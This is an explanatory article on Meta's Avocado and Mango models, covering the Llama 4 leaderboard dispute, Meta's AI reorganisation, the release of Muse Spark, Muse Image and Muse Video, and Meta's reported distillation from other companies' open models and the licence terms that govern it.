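# Avocado and Mango: Meta Superintelligence Labs' first frontier models, from report to release

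## Meta's AI effort in 2025 and the December reports of two new models

Avocado and Mango were internal codenames for two AI projects at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Avocado was a language model, a system that reads and writes text and computer code. Mango covered images and video. CNBC, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal made the names public in December 2025. Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark in April 2026, and Mango as Muse Image and Muse Video that July. 凤凰网's *Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Business Insider's reporting, links the codenames to the released products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had already confirmed some of the codenames on a podcast.

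The reports drew attention partly because Avocado was to be the first big product of Meta's very expensive rebuilding of its AI work. They also suggested that Meta, known for giving its language models away, might not do the same with this one.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which hold what it has learned. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them on a given fragment of text. Meta divided parts of the network into 128 "experts", and each fragment goes to just one of them, plus a shared expert that processes every fragment. This makes the model cheaper to run, although all 400 billion weights still have to be in memory.

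An open-weight model has weights that outsiders can download. They can then run the model on their own machines, train it further for their own purposes, and remove safety training they dislike. The developer cannot recall the copies. Meta and much of the press call such models "open source", but strictly, an open-source model must also come with more than the weights, such as the training code and information about the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately.

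The developer of a closed, or "proprietary", model keeps the weights to itself. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back. The developer can charge for each request, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model at will.

Llama was Meta's family of downloadable language models, begun in 2023. In *Meta’s AI Ambitions Pivot Amid Llama Setbacks*, Kumaresan (2026) recalls that Zuckerberg had predicted Llama would set the standard for the industry and democratize access to AI. When Meta launched the fourth generation, it still described openness as "good for developers, good for Meta, and good for the world".

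### Llama 4

Zuckerberg had set high expectations for that fourth generation. In January 2025 he said the aim for Llama 4 was to lead the field, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison collected on a blog about language models. Willison (2025) also includes some of Zuckerberg's later comments.

Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company offered two models for download, Maverick and the smaller Scout, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion weights and was still in training. Meta had already trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, and claimed that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Outsiders could not check this claim because Meta did not release Behemoth. Nine months later, a set of technical notes, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), still listed it only as a preview.

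The most damaging episode involved Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by a group called LMArena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Meta's announcement advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick and, in the same sentence, attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

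Within days, LMArena objected in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, tightened its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the rankings. That version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A social media post embedded in the article puts it 32nd.

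Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not forbid customized entries and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's vice-president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied the more serious charge that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Still, a reader of the launch post would naturally have assumed that the score of 1417 belonged to the model Meta was releasing, when it belonged to a customized version.

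Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before the launch. Because Arena scores are noisy, a developer who publishes only the top score is likely to overstate how good its model is. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed error, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. The finding does not establish how Meta picked the version that scored 1417. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

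That spring, Zuckerberg more or less conceded the central point. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could top the Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who left Meta after more than a decade to found a startup, was blunter. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to a summary by the AI news site The Decoder. LeCun was leaving Meta and had little reason to be kind, but his account on this point matches what LMArena had already established.

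LeCun also described the consequence inside the company: Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

### Scale AI, MSL and TBD Lab

Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty happy with the first set of Llama 4 releases" and that more models were on their way. He now says that Llama 4's trajectory had left Meta unhappy, and in private he was already looking for someone to start over. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) gives the account that he and Wang told in October 2026. Shortly after Llama 4 launched in April 2025, Zuckerberg messaged Wang, then the head of the startup Scale AI, to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo saying that in Zuckerberg's place he would rely on a small number of very good people and be willing to begin from scratch.

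There is a wide gap between being pleased with two releases and being unhappy with the trajectory, though the two don't strictly contradict each other. That gap is relevant to the Meta spokesperson's December denial of a delay.

Scale AI's main business was preparing the data on which other companies train their models. On 12 June 2025 it announced that Meta was investing $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, at a valuation of more than $29 billion (Fortune, 2025). Wang would move to Meta with a small group of Scale employees while keeping a seat on Scale's board. Meta reportedly took its stake in nonvoting shares, which suggests that control of Scale was not its main aim. A separate article in Fortune (2025) called the deal the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made to get the staff.

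On 30 June, Meta reorganised its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), led by Wang as chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, described the move as a bet on "superintelligence", meaning AI that would far exceed human ability. Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, with pay packages that Keegan, in *Falling behind its rivals and facing internal tension*, compares to those of professional basketball players. Within MSL, Wang also leads TBD Lab, a small group that builds Meta's largest models and developed Avocado.

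### Three reports in December

CNBC published first, on 9 December. Citing unnamed people familiar with the work, it described Avocado as a successor to Llama that TBD Lab was building and that "could be" proprietary. People inside Meta had expected the model by the end of 2025, but the plan had moved to the first quarter of 2026. eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* relays the sources' account that the model was "wrestling with" performance tests meant to ensure it would be well received. Keegan's summary adds that the new team kept itself apart and had friction with the rest of the company.

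Meta answered on timing. Its model training was "going according to plan", a spokesperson told CNBC, and had seen "no meaningful timing changes".

The spokesperson's denial is weak evidence against a delay. The spokesperson was talking about training, while CNBC's sources were talking about the release, and a model can finish training on schedule and then spend weeks in testing. The spokesperson also may not have considered a move from late December to, say, February "meaningful". The sources and the spokesperson could therefore both have been telling the truth. Meta had announced no date for Avocado, so outsiders had no schedule to compare with. The denial also did not address whether the model would be closed.

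A day later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Avocado was expected "sometime next spring" and that Meta might launch it as a closed model that it could sell access to. According to the article, Zuckerberg was taking part in day-to-day work and turning the company toward a model that customers would pay for, and the team was training Avocado partly with the help of other companies' models. The sources were again anonymous, "people familiar with the matter" who would not speak publicly about internal plans.

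Bloomberg was as careful as CNBC in its wording on openness. The Los Angeles Times reprinted the Bloomberg article on 12 December as *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025), with the "may be" intact. Other coverage was less careful. In The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, the model "is expected to launch" closed. eWeek's headline described a pivot from open source, though the article itself referred to a potential U-turn. Someone who read only such summaries could easily have concluded that Meta had decided to close the model, when CNBC and Bloomberg had reported only that it was considering this.

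The Wall Street Journal's report of 18 December drew on an internal question-and-answer session held that day, at which Wang and Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, explained the plans to staff. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, Mango would handle visual content, Avocado would be especially good at programming, and Meta intended to release both in the first half of 2026.

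Mango had not been publicly known before, and it filled an obvious gap. Google had recently released an image model called Nano Banana Pro, and OpenAI had responded within weeks with GPT Image 1.5, while Meta was working with outside companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, on Vibes, its feed of AI-generated video.

Wang also mentioned world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave, largely from images and video, to predict what will happen next and what an action would change. While a language model might learn from text that an unsupported cup falls, a world model should be able to predict the fall from a picture of the table. According to the version of Wang's remarks in Ammon News' *Meta is developing a new image and video model*, such models would understand visual information and be able to reason, plan and act without training on every possible situation.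 This work was at an early stage, according to TMTPost's *Meta Reported to Develop New AI Image and Video Model Mango*, and the release date applied only to Mango and Avocado.

Accounts of the Journal's sourcing differ a little. The Decoder credits Wang's internal statements, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models to Take On OpenAI and Google* credits people familiar with the matter, and Gülen (2025), in *Meta Platforms developing Mango AI for images and videos*, cites sources who talked to the newspaper. All three are probably right, since Wang and Cox spoke to staff, not to the press, and someone who stayed anonymous must have passed their remarks on. The report therefore depended on that source having relayed the session accurately. The plan itself came from the man running the project, which makes it firmer than an unnamed employee's impression of where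 things were heading. But he was presenting it to the people who had to carry it out, and managers tend to be optimistic on such occasions.

Named executives were the source for the two models' purposes and the target of mid-2026 at the latest. Only anonymous sources reported the slip from 2025, the friction between teams and the possibility that Avocado would be a closed model.

### Where the dates disagree

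CNBC's launch window, the first quarter, ended on 31 March 2026. Bloomberg's window, spring, began on 20 March by the astronomical calendar or 1 March by the meteorological one. The two therefore overlapped by a month at most, and by less than two weeks under the astronomical definition. The Journal's window, the first half of the year, included both, so it was consistent with either report. A launch in the last days of March would have fit all three.

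The reported dates may differ because the sources knew different things, or because Meta had no fixed date and people close to the project were passing on their own guesses. Retelling added further discrepancies. Gülen, for example, writes that Mango was planned for "early 2026", a narrower window than the target Wang gave.

Zuckerberg's later recollections suggest that the outcome was still uncertain at the end of 2025. "We haven't seen the models yet," he said of that time in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published in October 2026. He recalled being excited by the progress but also being about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion, and asking Wang whether it was going to work. The figure was offhand, but according to Witman, Meta's capital spending rose from $72.2 billion in 2025 to a planned $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Meta's finance chief, Susan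 Li, raised the same worry with Wang several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii that winter. Wang remembers Li saying that everything would be fine if the model was good, but that if it was bad the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

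## From internal models to public release, January to July 2026

The first, partial answer to Li's worry came on January 21, when Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, spoke at a press briefing on the sidelines of the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that MSL had delivered its first high-profile models internally that month and that they were "very good". He added that the team was not quite six months into the work.

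Bosworth did not say which models he meant. Dastin (2026), in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, mentioned Avocado and Mango only as background from the December reports. Avocado was very likely one of the models, since an internal memo had announced a day earlier that the first stage of its training was complete. Mango may have been another, but that is a guess. Bosworth's "very good" was an executive's opinion of an unfinished product, since he also said that "a tremendous amount of work" remained before such a model was usable.

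### The memo on Avocado's base model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous dataset, and picks up facts, languages and some ability to reason. The resulting base model is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, for example, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, work through hard problems and use tools such as web search.

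Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL, wrote the memo, which covered only the first stage. The Information reported on it, and Times of AI's *Meta’s Avocado AI Model Reportedly Outperforming Rivals Even Before Launch* dates it to 20 January. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, Fu called Avocado Meta's most capable pre-trained base model. She said it beat the best freely available base models and could compete with leading post-trained models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance. Fu also claimed that better data and changes to the training method made Avocado's use of computing power ten times as efficient as Llama 4 Maverick's and a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth's.

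Being Meta's most capable base model was a low bar, because the earlier ones were Llama 4. The comparison with finished rivals is more impressive, but it covers areas that depend mostly on pre-training. The reported claims did not extend to reasoning or programming, which depend more on post-training. The two efficiency figures are also a little odd together, since they imply that Maverick was ten times as efficient as Behemoth. Meta had trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, so perhaps the calculation left out the compute used to train Behemoth.

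### The March delay

On 12 March, The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado to at least May. The release had been planned for mid-March, and the newspaper had three sources, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. In internal tests, the model had performed worse than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in logical reasoning, programming and writing.

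In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns*, two of the sources said Avocado performed better than Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, from March 2025, but worse than Gemini 3.0, from that November. By this account, Meta was between four months and a year behind Google. The leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's products, but had not reached a decision.

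Reuters's own source also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected it in May or June. This adds some support to the earlier report, although the same person may have talked to both news outlets. In *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026) quote a Meta spokesperson as saying that the next model would be "good" but, above all, would show how fast Meta was improving, and that people would see the company's work "very soon". The spokesperson denied neither the delay nor the test results. Meta would probably have promised more than a "good" model if it had expected to take the lead.

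Meta launched the model on 8 April, less than four weeks after the report and about three weeks before the earliest launch date in it, so "very soon" was right. Either the sources had the date wrong or Meta changed its plans. Their account of how the model compared with its rivals proved more accurate.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Avocado as Muse Spark. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* reported that the model accepts voice, text and images but answers only in text. Meta made it available immediately for free in the Meta AI app and website, and in May began extending it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses. Among outside developers, only selected partners got access to the API, through a private preview.

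Meta described the model as "small and fast by design" in its product announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), and said a larger generation was already in development. Users could choose between an Instant mode for quick answers and a Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A third mode, Contemplating, was to be rolled out gradually.

Meta's most striking technical claim was that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth of the computation. It made this claim in a longer, technical post with the same title, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). To measure this, Meta fitted a series of small models with a scaling law, which is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Performance tends to improve quite regularly with scale, so researchers can use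 a few small training runs to predict the result of a large one.

An example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose engineers train three small models with the new recipe, using 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and the models get 40%, 32% and 25.6% of test questions wrong. Each tenfold increase in computation leaves 80% of the previous error, so the error after $C$ units is

$$E(C) = 40\% \times 0.8^{\log_{10} C}.$$

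The formula predicts an error of about 20.5% at 1,000 units of computation, without anyone having to train a model of that size. If the old model had the same error but took 10,000 units to train, the new recipe needs a tenth of the computation.

The extrapolation is the weak point. If each tenfold increase left 82% of the error instead of 80%, the new recipe would need about 2,400 units to match the old model, and the saving would shrink from tenfold to roughly fourfold. The saving can also depend on which level of performance the engineers compare. Meta's figure concerns pre-training alone, so it does not cover post-training or answering users' questions. It agrees with the tenfold gain in Fu's memo, but both numbers came from inside Meta, so this isn't independent confirmation.

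### Thinking time and parallel agents

After pre-training, Meta used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This tends to produce models that reason at length, because doing so often helps. But every token (a word or fragment of a word) costs money and keeps the user waiting, and Meta has billions of users. So Meta rewarded correct answers and penalized thinking time.

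Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens of reasoning subtracts 0.05. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens then scores 0.5, and the same answer after 4,000 tokens scores 0.8. A wrong answer after 1,000 tokens scores −0.05, so a short answer scores well only if it is correct. On some tests, including problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Meta saw the model first improve by thinking longer, then learn to solve the problems in far fewer tokens. After that, the model lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

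Outside measurements suggest that the penalty worked. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which had early access, published its results on launch day in *Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark used 58 million tokens to complete the firm's set of tests, about as many as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 120 million and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million.

Contemplating mode uses more computation without making the user wait much longer. Several copies of the model, which Meta calls agents, work on the same problem at once. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. Four agents that each think for five minutes use twenty minutes' worth of computation, but the user waits little more than five. Meta reported a score of 58% with this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set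 of very hard questions written by experts. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% without it, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

### How good it was at launch

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. That put Meta back within a few points of the leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which both scored 57. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, had scored 18. Part of the gain over Maverick came from step-by-step reasoning, which Maverick lacked, so the gain doesn't measure the improvement in pre-training alone.

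| Test (April 2026) | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 | 57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 80.5% | 82.4% | not given |
| GDPval-AA (realistic office work) | 1427 | 1320 | 1676 |

Muse Spark was strongest with images, where only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it. It was weaker at agentic work, meaning long tasks that take a model many steps with little supervision. On a hard test of command-line work, it trailed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6.

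Meta acknowledged this, listing "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows" among the model's performance gaps, and an executive told Axios that the model was not a new state of the art. Avocado was meant to be especially good at programming, according to the December account of Wang's session with staff. Muse Spark could build small websites and games from a description, as Meta advertised, but professional programming is much harder. The first release therefore fell short on its main stated purpose, much as the March sources had said.

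As part of its effort to catch up with its rivals, Meta asked thousands of engineers to use its in-house coding agent, MetaCode, in their daily work, according to Mann in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Maher Saba, who runs the applied AI engineering organisation, asked engineers across the company for at least one code change a week. An internal memo quoted by Fortune (2026) described Saba's unit as building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster".

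Meta released the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July and began selling access to it through an API. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Muse Spark 1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), its coding score improved a lot, from 59 to 71. Its overall score was 51, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

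On the version of the index in use by July, the update scored 51 and the original Muse Spark scored 43, a gain of eight points. April's score of 52 came from an earlier version of the index, so the 51 does not represent a decline.

### Muse Image and Muse Video

Meta released part of Mango, Muse Image, to the public on 7 July. It also previewed Muse Video, which it said was "coming soon". Quartz (2026) noted that Meta gave no release date.

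Many image generators turn a written request directly into a picture. Muse Image can also search the web, write and run code, and inspect its own drafts, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) explains. This helps with QR codes, because a generator that draws one directly will often produce a convincing square that no phone can read. Muse Image can write code that produces a correct QR code, check that it scans, and then build the rest of the picture around it.

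The model can edit a small fault in a draft, or start again if the fault is larger. Meta says that this behaviour emerged in reinforcement learning, rather than by design, because corrected images earned higher rewards. Meta also compared two ways of using extra computation on an image. Generating several images and keeping the best one helped at first but soon stopped helping, while using the same computation for reasoning brought larger gains.

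Muse Video produces clips with sound, but Meta acknowledged that the model still had trouble matching sound to picture and making fast motion look physically right. As of 5 July, Muse Image ranked second for generating and editing images on Arena, the voting site at the centre of the Llama 4 dispute. Muse Video, which the public could not yet use, ranked third there for making video from text.

Muse Image was available in the Meta AI app and on its website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in some countries, with Facebook to follow. According to Quartz's account of CNBC's reporting, Meta had until then relied on outside suppliers such as Midjourney and Black Forest Labs for image generation in Meta AI, and it intended to bring that work in-house.

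One feature caused trouble immediately. A user could type @ and the name of any public Instagram account, and Muse Image would use that account's content to make a new picture (Engadget, *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt*). Meta had switched this on by default. Account holders who objected had to opt out in their settings (The Next Web, *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model*). Meta argued that the setting gave people control over their public content. But many people would not have known the feature existed, and a public account often includes photos of friends and relatives who don't control its settings.

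On 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta withdrew the feature, writing in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". The withdrawal removed a convenient shortcut, but Muse Image still accepts uploaded photos, so a user can presumably save someone's picture from Instagram and upload it. Images made in the Meta AI app and on its website carry an invisible watermark, which can help show that a picture is artificial but does not stop anyone from making it.

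### Matching the codenames to the products

The evidence is strongest for Avocado. Axios, which had talked to Meta, identified Muse Spark as Avocado on launch day. Zuckerberg and Wang confirmed some of the fruit names on Cheeky Pint in October. In November, Business Insider, citing a person familiar with the matter, also covered Mango and identified a third codename, Watermelon, as the newer Muse Wonder.

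The Business Insider report is the main source that explicitly links Mango to Muse Image and Muse Video, but there is little reason to doubt the link. The December reports described Mango as an image and video project at MSL, and these were the first image and video models MSL produced.

Meta's decision to stop naming its models after fruit prompted the November report. According to the source, the names no longer suited the image of a company building frontier AI. Wang had explained it more simply on the podcast, according to 凤凰网, saying that the team had run out of fruit. He joked that perhaps only the durian was bigger than a watermelon, and that the team did not plan to go there.

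### Muse Wonder

Meta updated Muse Spark twice more over the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), published in August, gave that version a score of 54, which was 11 points above the April model on the same version of the index and tied Meta for third place among American labs. Muse Spark 1.3 was notable mainly for its price. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated in September that it cost $0.55 per test task, while three rival models with the same score cost between $0.94 and $1.23.

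On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Euronews' *What to know about Meta's new 'Wonder' AI models* (2026) described them as the company's "most capable" models. Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agentic tasks, where the first Muse Spark had been weak.

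## The report that Avocado learned from other companies' models

Bloomberg's December article also reported that TBD Lab was distilling from rivals' models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, "as part of the training process" for Avocado. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. The claim came from the same anonymous people who told Bloomberg that Meta might make Avocado a closed model.

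This wording is vague. "Including" means there could be other teachers, and "part" of the training could mean anything from a few thousand practice problems to a large share of the data. Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, add that it is unclear which Qwen model Meta used. They also mistakenly describe OpenAI's contribution as proprietary systems, when gpt-oss is open-weight, as are Gemma and most Qwen models.

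### How distillation works

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 200,000 entries. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text.

One form of distillation uses the teacher's whole list of probabilities instead. Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its list is from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

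$$L = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities are identical to the teacher's.

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has just three tokens:

| Next token | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
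| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| floor | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The loss before the adjustment is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.0851.$$

Afterwards it is about 0.007. If the original text continued with "mat", ordinary training would treat "floor" and "roof" as simply wrong. The teacher's list also shows that "floor" is a reasonable continuation, and twice as likely as "roof", so the student can learn more from each token.

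In the other form of distillation, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. The student sees only the tokens the teacher chose. If the teacher completes the sentence a thousand times, about 700 completions will contain "mat", 200 "floor" and 100 "roof", so the student can still approach the same probabilities, but it needs many more examples. The advantage is that engineers can discard bad answers, for instance by having the teacher generate eight solutions to a mathematics problem and keeping only the correct ones. A student trained on this selection can become more reliable than its teacher.

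Training on written answers also works between unrelated models, while matching probabilities is difficult if the models' vocabularies differ. One model may treat "strawberry" as a single token, while another splits it into "straw" and "berry". The first then has a probability for the whole word and the second has one for "straw", which could also be the start of "strawman", so the two can't be compared directly. Engineers can convert one model's probabilities into the other's approximately, but this takes work and loses information.

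Neither Bloomberg nor Meta specified whether Meta used the teachers' written answers or their probabilities. Written answers are the more likely guess, because Meta could have used teachers from three companies without reconciling three vocabularies. But using probabilities was also possible, because Meta could run open-weight teachers on its own machines and record all their probabilities. A developer can even adopt a rival's vocabulary. Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a model that uses an OpenAI vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

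### What Meta confirmed

Meta confirmed part of the claim when it launched Muse Spark in April. In a statement that Quartz (2026) reproduced, a spokesperson said that Meta, like others in the industry, used distillation "to learn from openly available AI models" and had "strict safeguards in place". The spokesperson did not name the models. Quartz listed Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google as the sources, but its article relied heavily on Bloomberg, so those names still depend on Bloomberg's reporting.

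The spokesperson was describing Meta's general practice, but gave the statement at the launch of Muse Spark, so it presumably applies to that model too. The spokesperson did not explain what the safeguards were. They might have been filters for false or censored answers, legal checks on licences, or both.

It also left out how much of the data came from other models, and at what stage of training Meta used it. Both details affect how to read Meta's claims about efficiency. Fu's January memo attributed some of Avocado's tenfold gain over Llama 4 Maverick to better data. If other models wrote some of that data, the calculation probably left out the computation that Google, OpenAI and Alibaba had used to build those models. If Meta used the other models' data only in post-training, the figure would be unaffected, because it covered only pre-training.

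Meta's safety reports don't appear to fill these gaps. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers what the finished model can do and how it behaves, and has no section on the sources of its training data. Its summary of results includes Qwen3 as a comparison in a test of social engineering, where Muse Spark scored 57.3 and Qwen3 scored 47.2.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) offers slightly more relevant evidence. Meta showed the model samples of its own training data and asked for criticism. The model endorsed most of the supervised examples, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer. The faults it reported included confident answers with unverifiable details, and reasoning that did not match the stated answer. These faults are common in both human and machine-written answers, and Meta did not say in that part of the report who or what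 wrote the examples.

### Objections to the choice of teachers

Zuckerberg had warned in January 2025 about state censorship in Chinese models, and The Decoder pointed out that using Qwen clashed with such warnings. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its evasions. If engineers ask a censored model about the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square and train a new model on its partial answers, the new model will tend to give partial answers too.

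But the engineers choose the questions. An algebra problem leaves little room for censorship, and they can check the answer before using it. The objection is therefore serious if Meta used Qwen's answers on history and politics, but weak if it used Qwen for mathematics and code. There is no public evidence of which it did. Testing Muse Spark in English and Chinese on subjects that Beijing censors would be more informative than a list of the models used to train it.

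Another objection is commercial. Particle's *Meta Plans Paid, Closed 'Avocado' AI* relays analysts' comments that Qwen's role might complicate sales to national-security customers and other sensitive buyers. Distillation gives no reason to fear that Muse Spark sends data to Alibaba, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and doesn't need its software. Subtler flaws are harder to rule out. If the teacher writes code with security holes, for example, the student might learn to do the same. Some buyers may also want nothing of Chinese origin in a product, whatever the technical risk. The problem was mostly hypothetical in April, when only selected partners could use the API, and became more immediate in July, when Meta began selling access.

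It is also awkward for a company to learn from models that others give away while keeping its own closed. But Google and OpenAI also publish some models and keep their best ones closed, and Meta had given away Llama models since 2023. Other labs have also used outside models as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western labs using Chinese models to produce training data, and gives Inkling, a model from the startup Thinking Machines, as an example. It also cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

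The fact that everyone does this is a weak defence, because if every company learned from open models and none released any, there would soon be no good ones to learn from. Meta itself was once stricter. Its 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other language models. The complaint became much weaker in August 2026, when Meta began releasing open-weight models again.

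### What the licences allowed

The three model families came with different terms. gpt-oss posed the fewest legal problems, because OpenAI released it in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that doesn't ban training other models on the outputs.

Gemma's terms allowed distillation but attached conditions. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a "Model Derivative" includes any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Google was already using this definition in March 2025. Anyone who distributes a derivative must give recipients a copy of the terms and bind them to Google's restrictions on use. Offering the model as an online service counts as distribution, so Meta could not have avoided these conditions by keeping the weights to itself.

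Whether Gemma's terms applied to Muse Spark depends on what "perform similarly" means. Meta could argue that it wanted a much stronger model than Gemma and used Gemma's answers only for certain tasks. Google could reply that imitating Gemma on those tasks is enough. The terms expressly include training on synthetic data written by Gemma, which supports Google's argument, but Google claims no rights in the outputs themselves.

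Qwen's terms depend on the version. Alibaba's original 2023 licence, the *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, banned using the outputs to improve other companies' language models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which covered the large Qwen2.5-72B, dropped the ban but required developers to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation of any model they trained with the outputs and made available. Companies using Qwen commercially in a product with more than 100 million monthly users also had to request a separate licence, and Meta's main apps are far above that limit. In April 2025 Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, without these conditions. If Meta used Qwen3, the current generation when TBD Lab began work, it probably faced little licensing risk.

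### The dispute over distilling closed models

To distil a closed model, the student's developer has to use the owner's product or API, and usually accepts a contract that forbids building a competitor. Google, for example, lets Gemma's users distil it under the conditions above, but the terms for Google models sold through Databricks forbid customers to use the outputs to develop a similar or competing product.

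This kind of distillation became a political issue in 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models and that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down. OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The models that Bloomberg named do not put Meta in the same position as DeepSeek, because their owners had chosen to publish them, or in Qwen's case very probably had.

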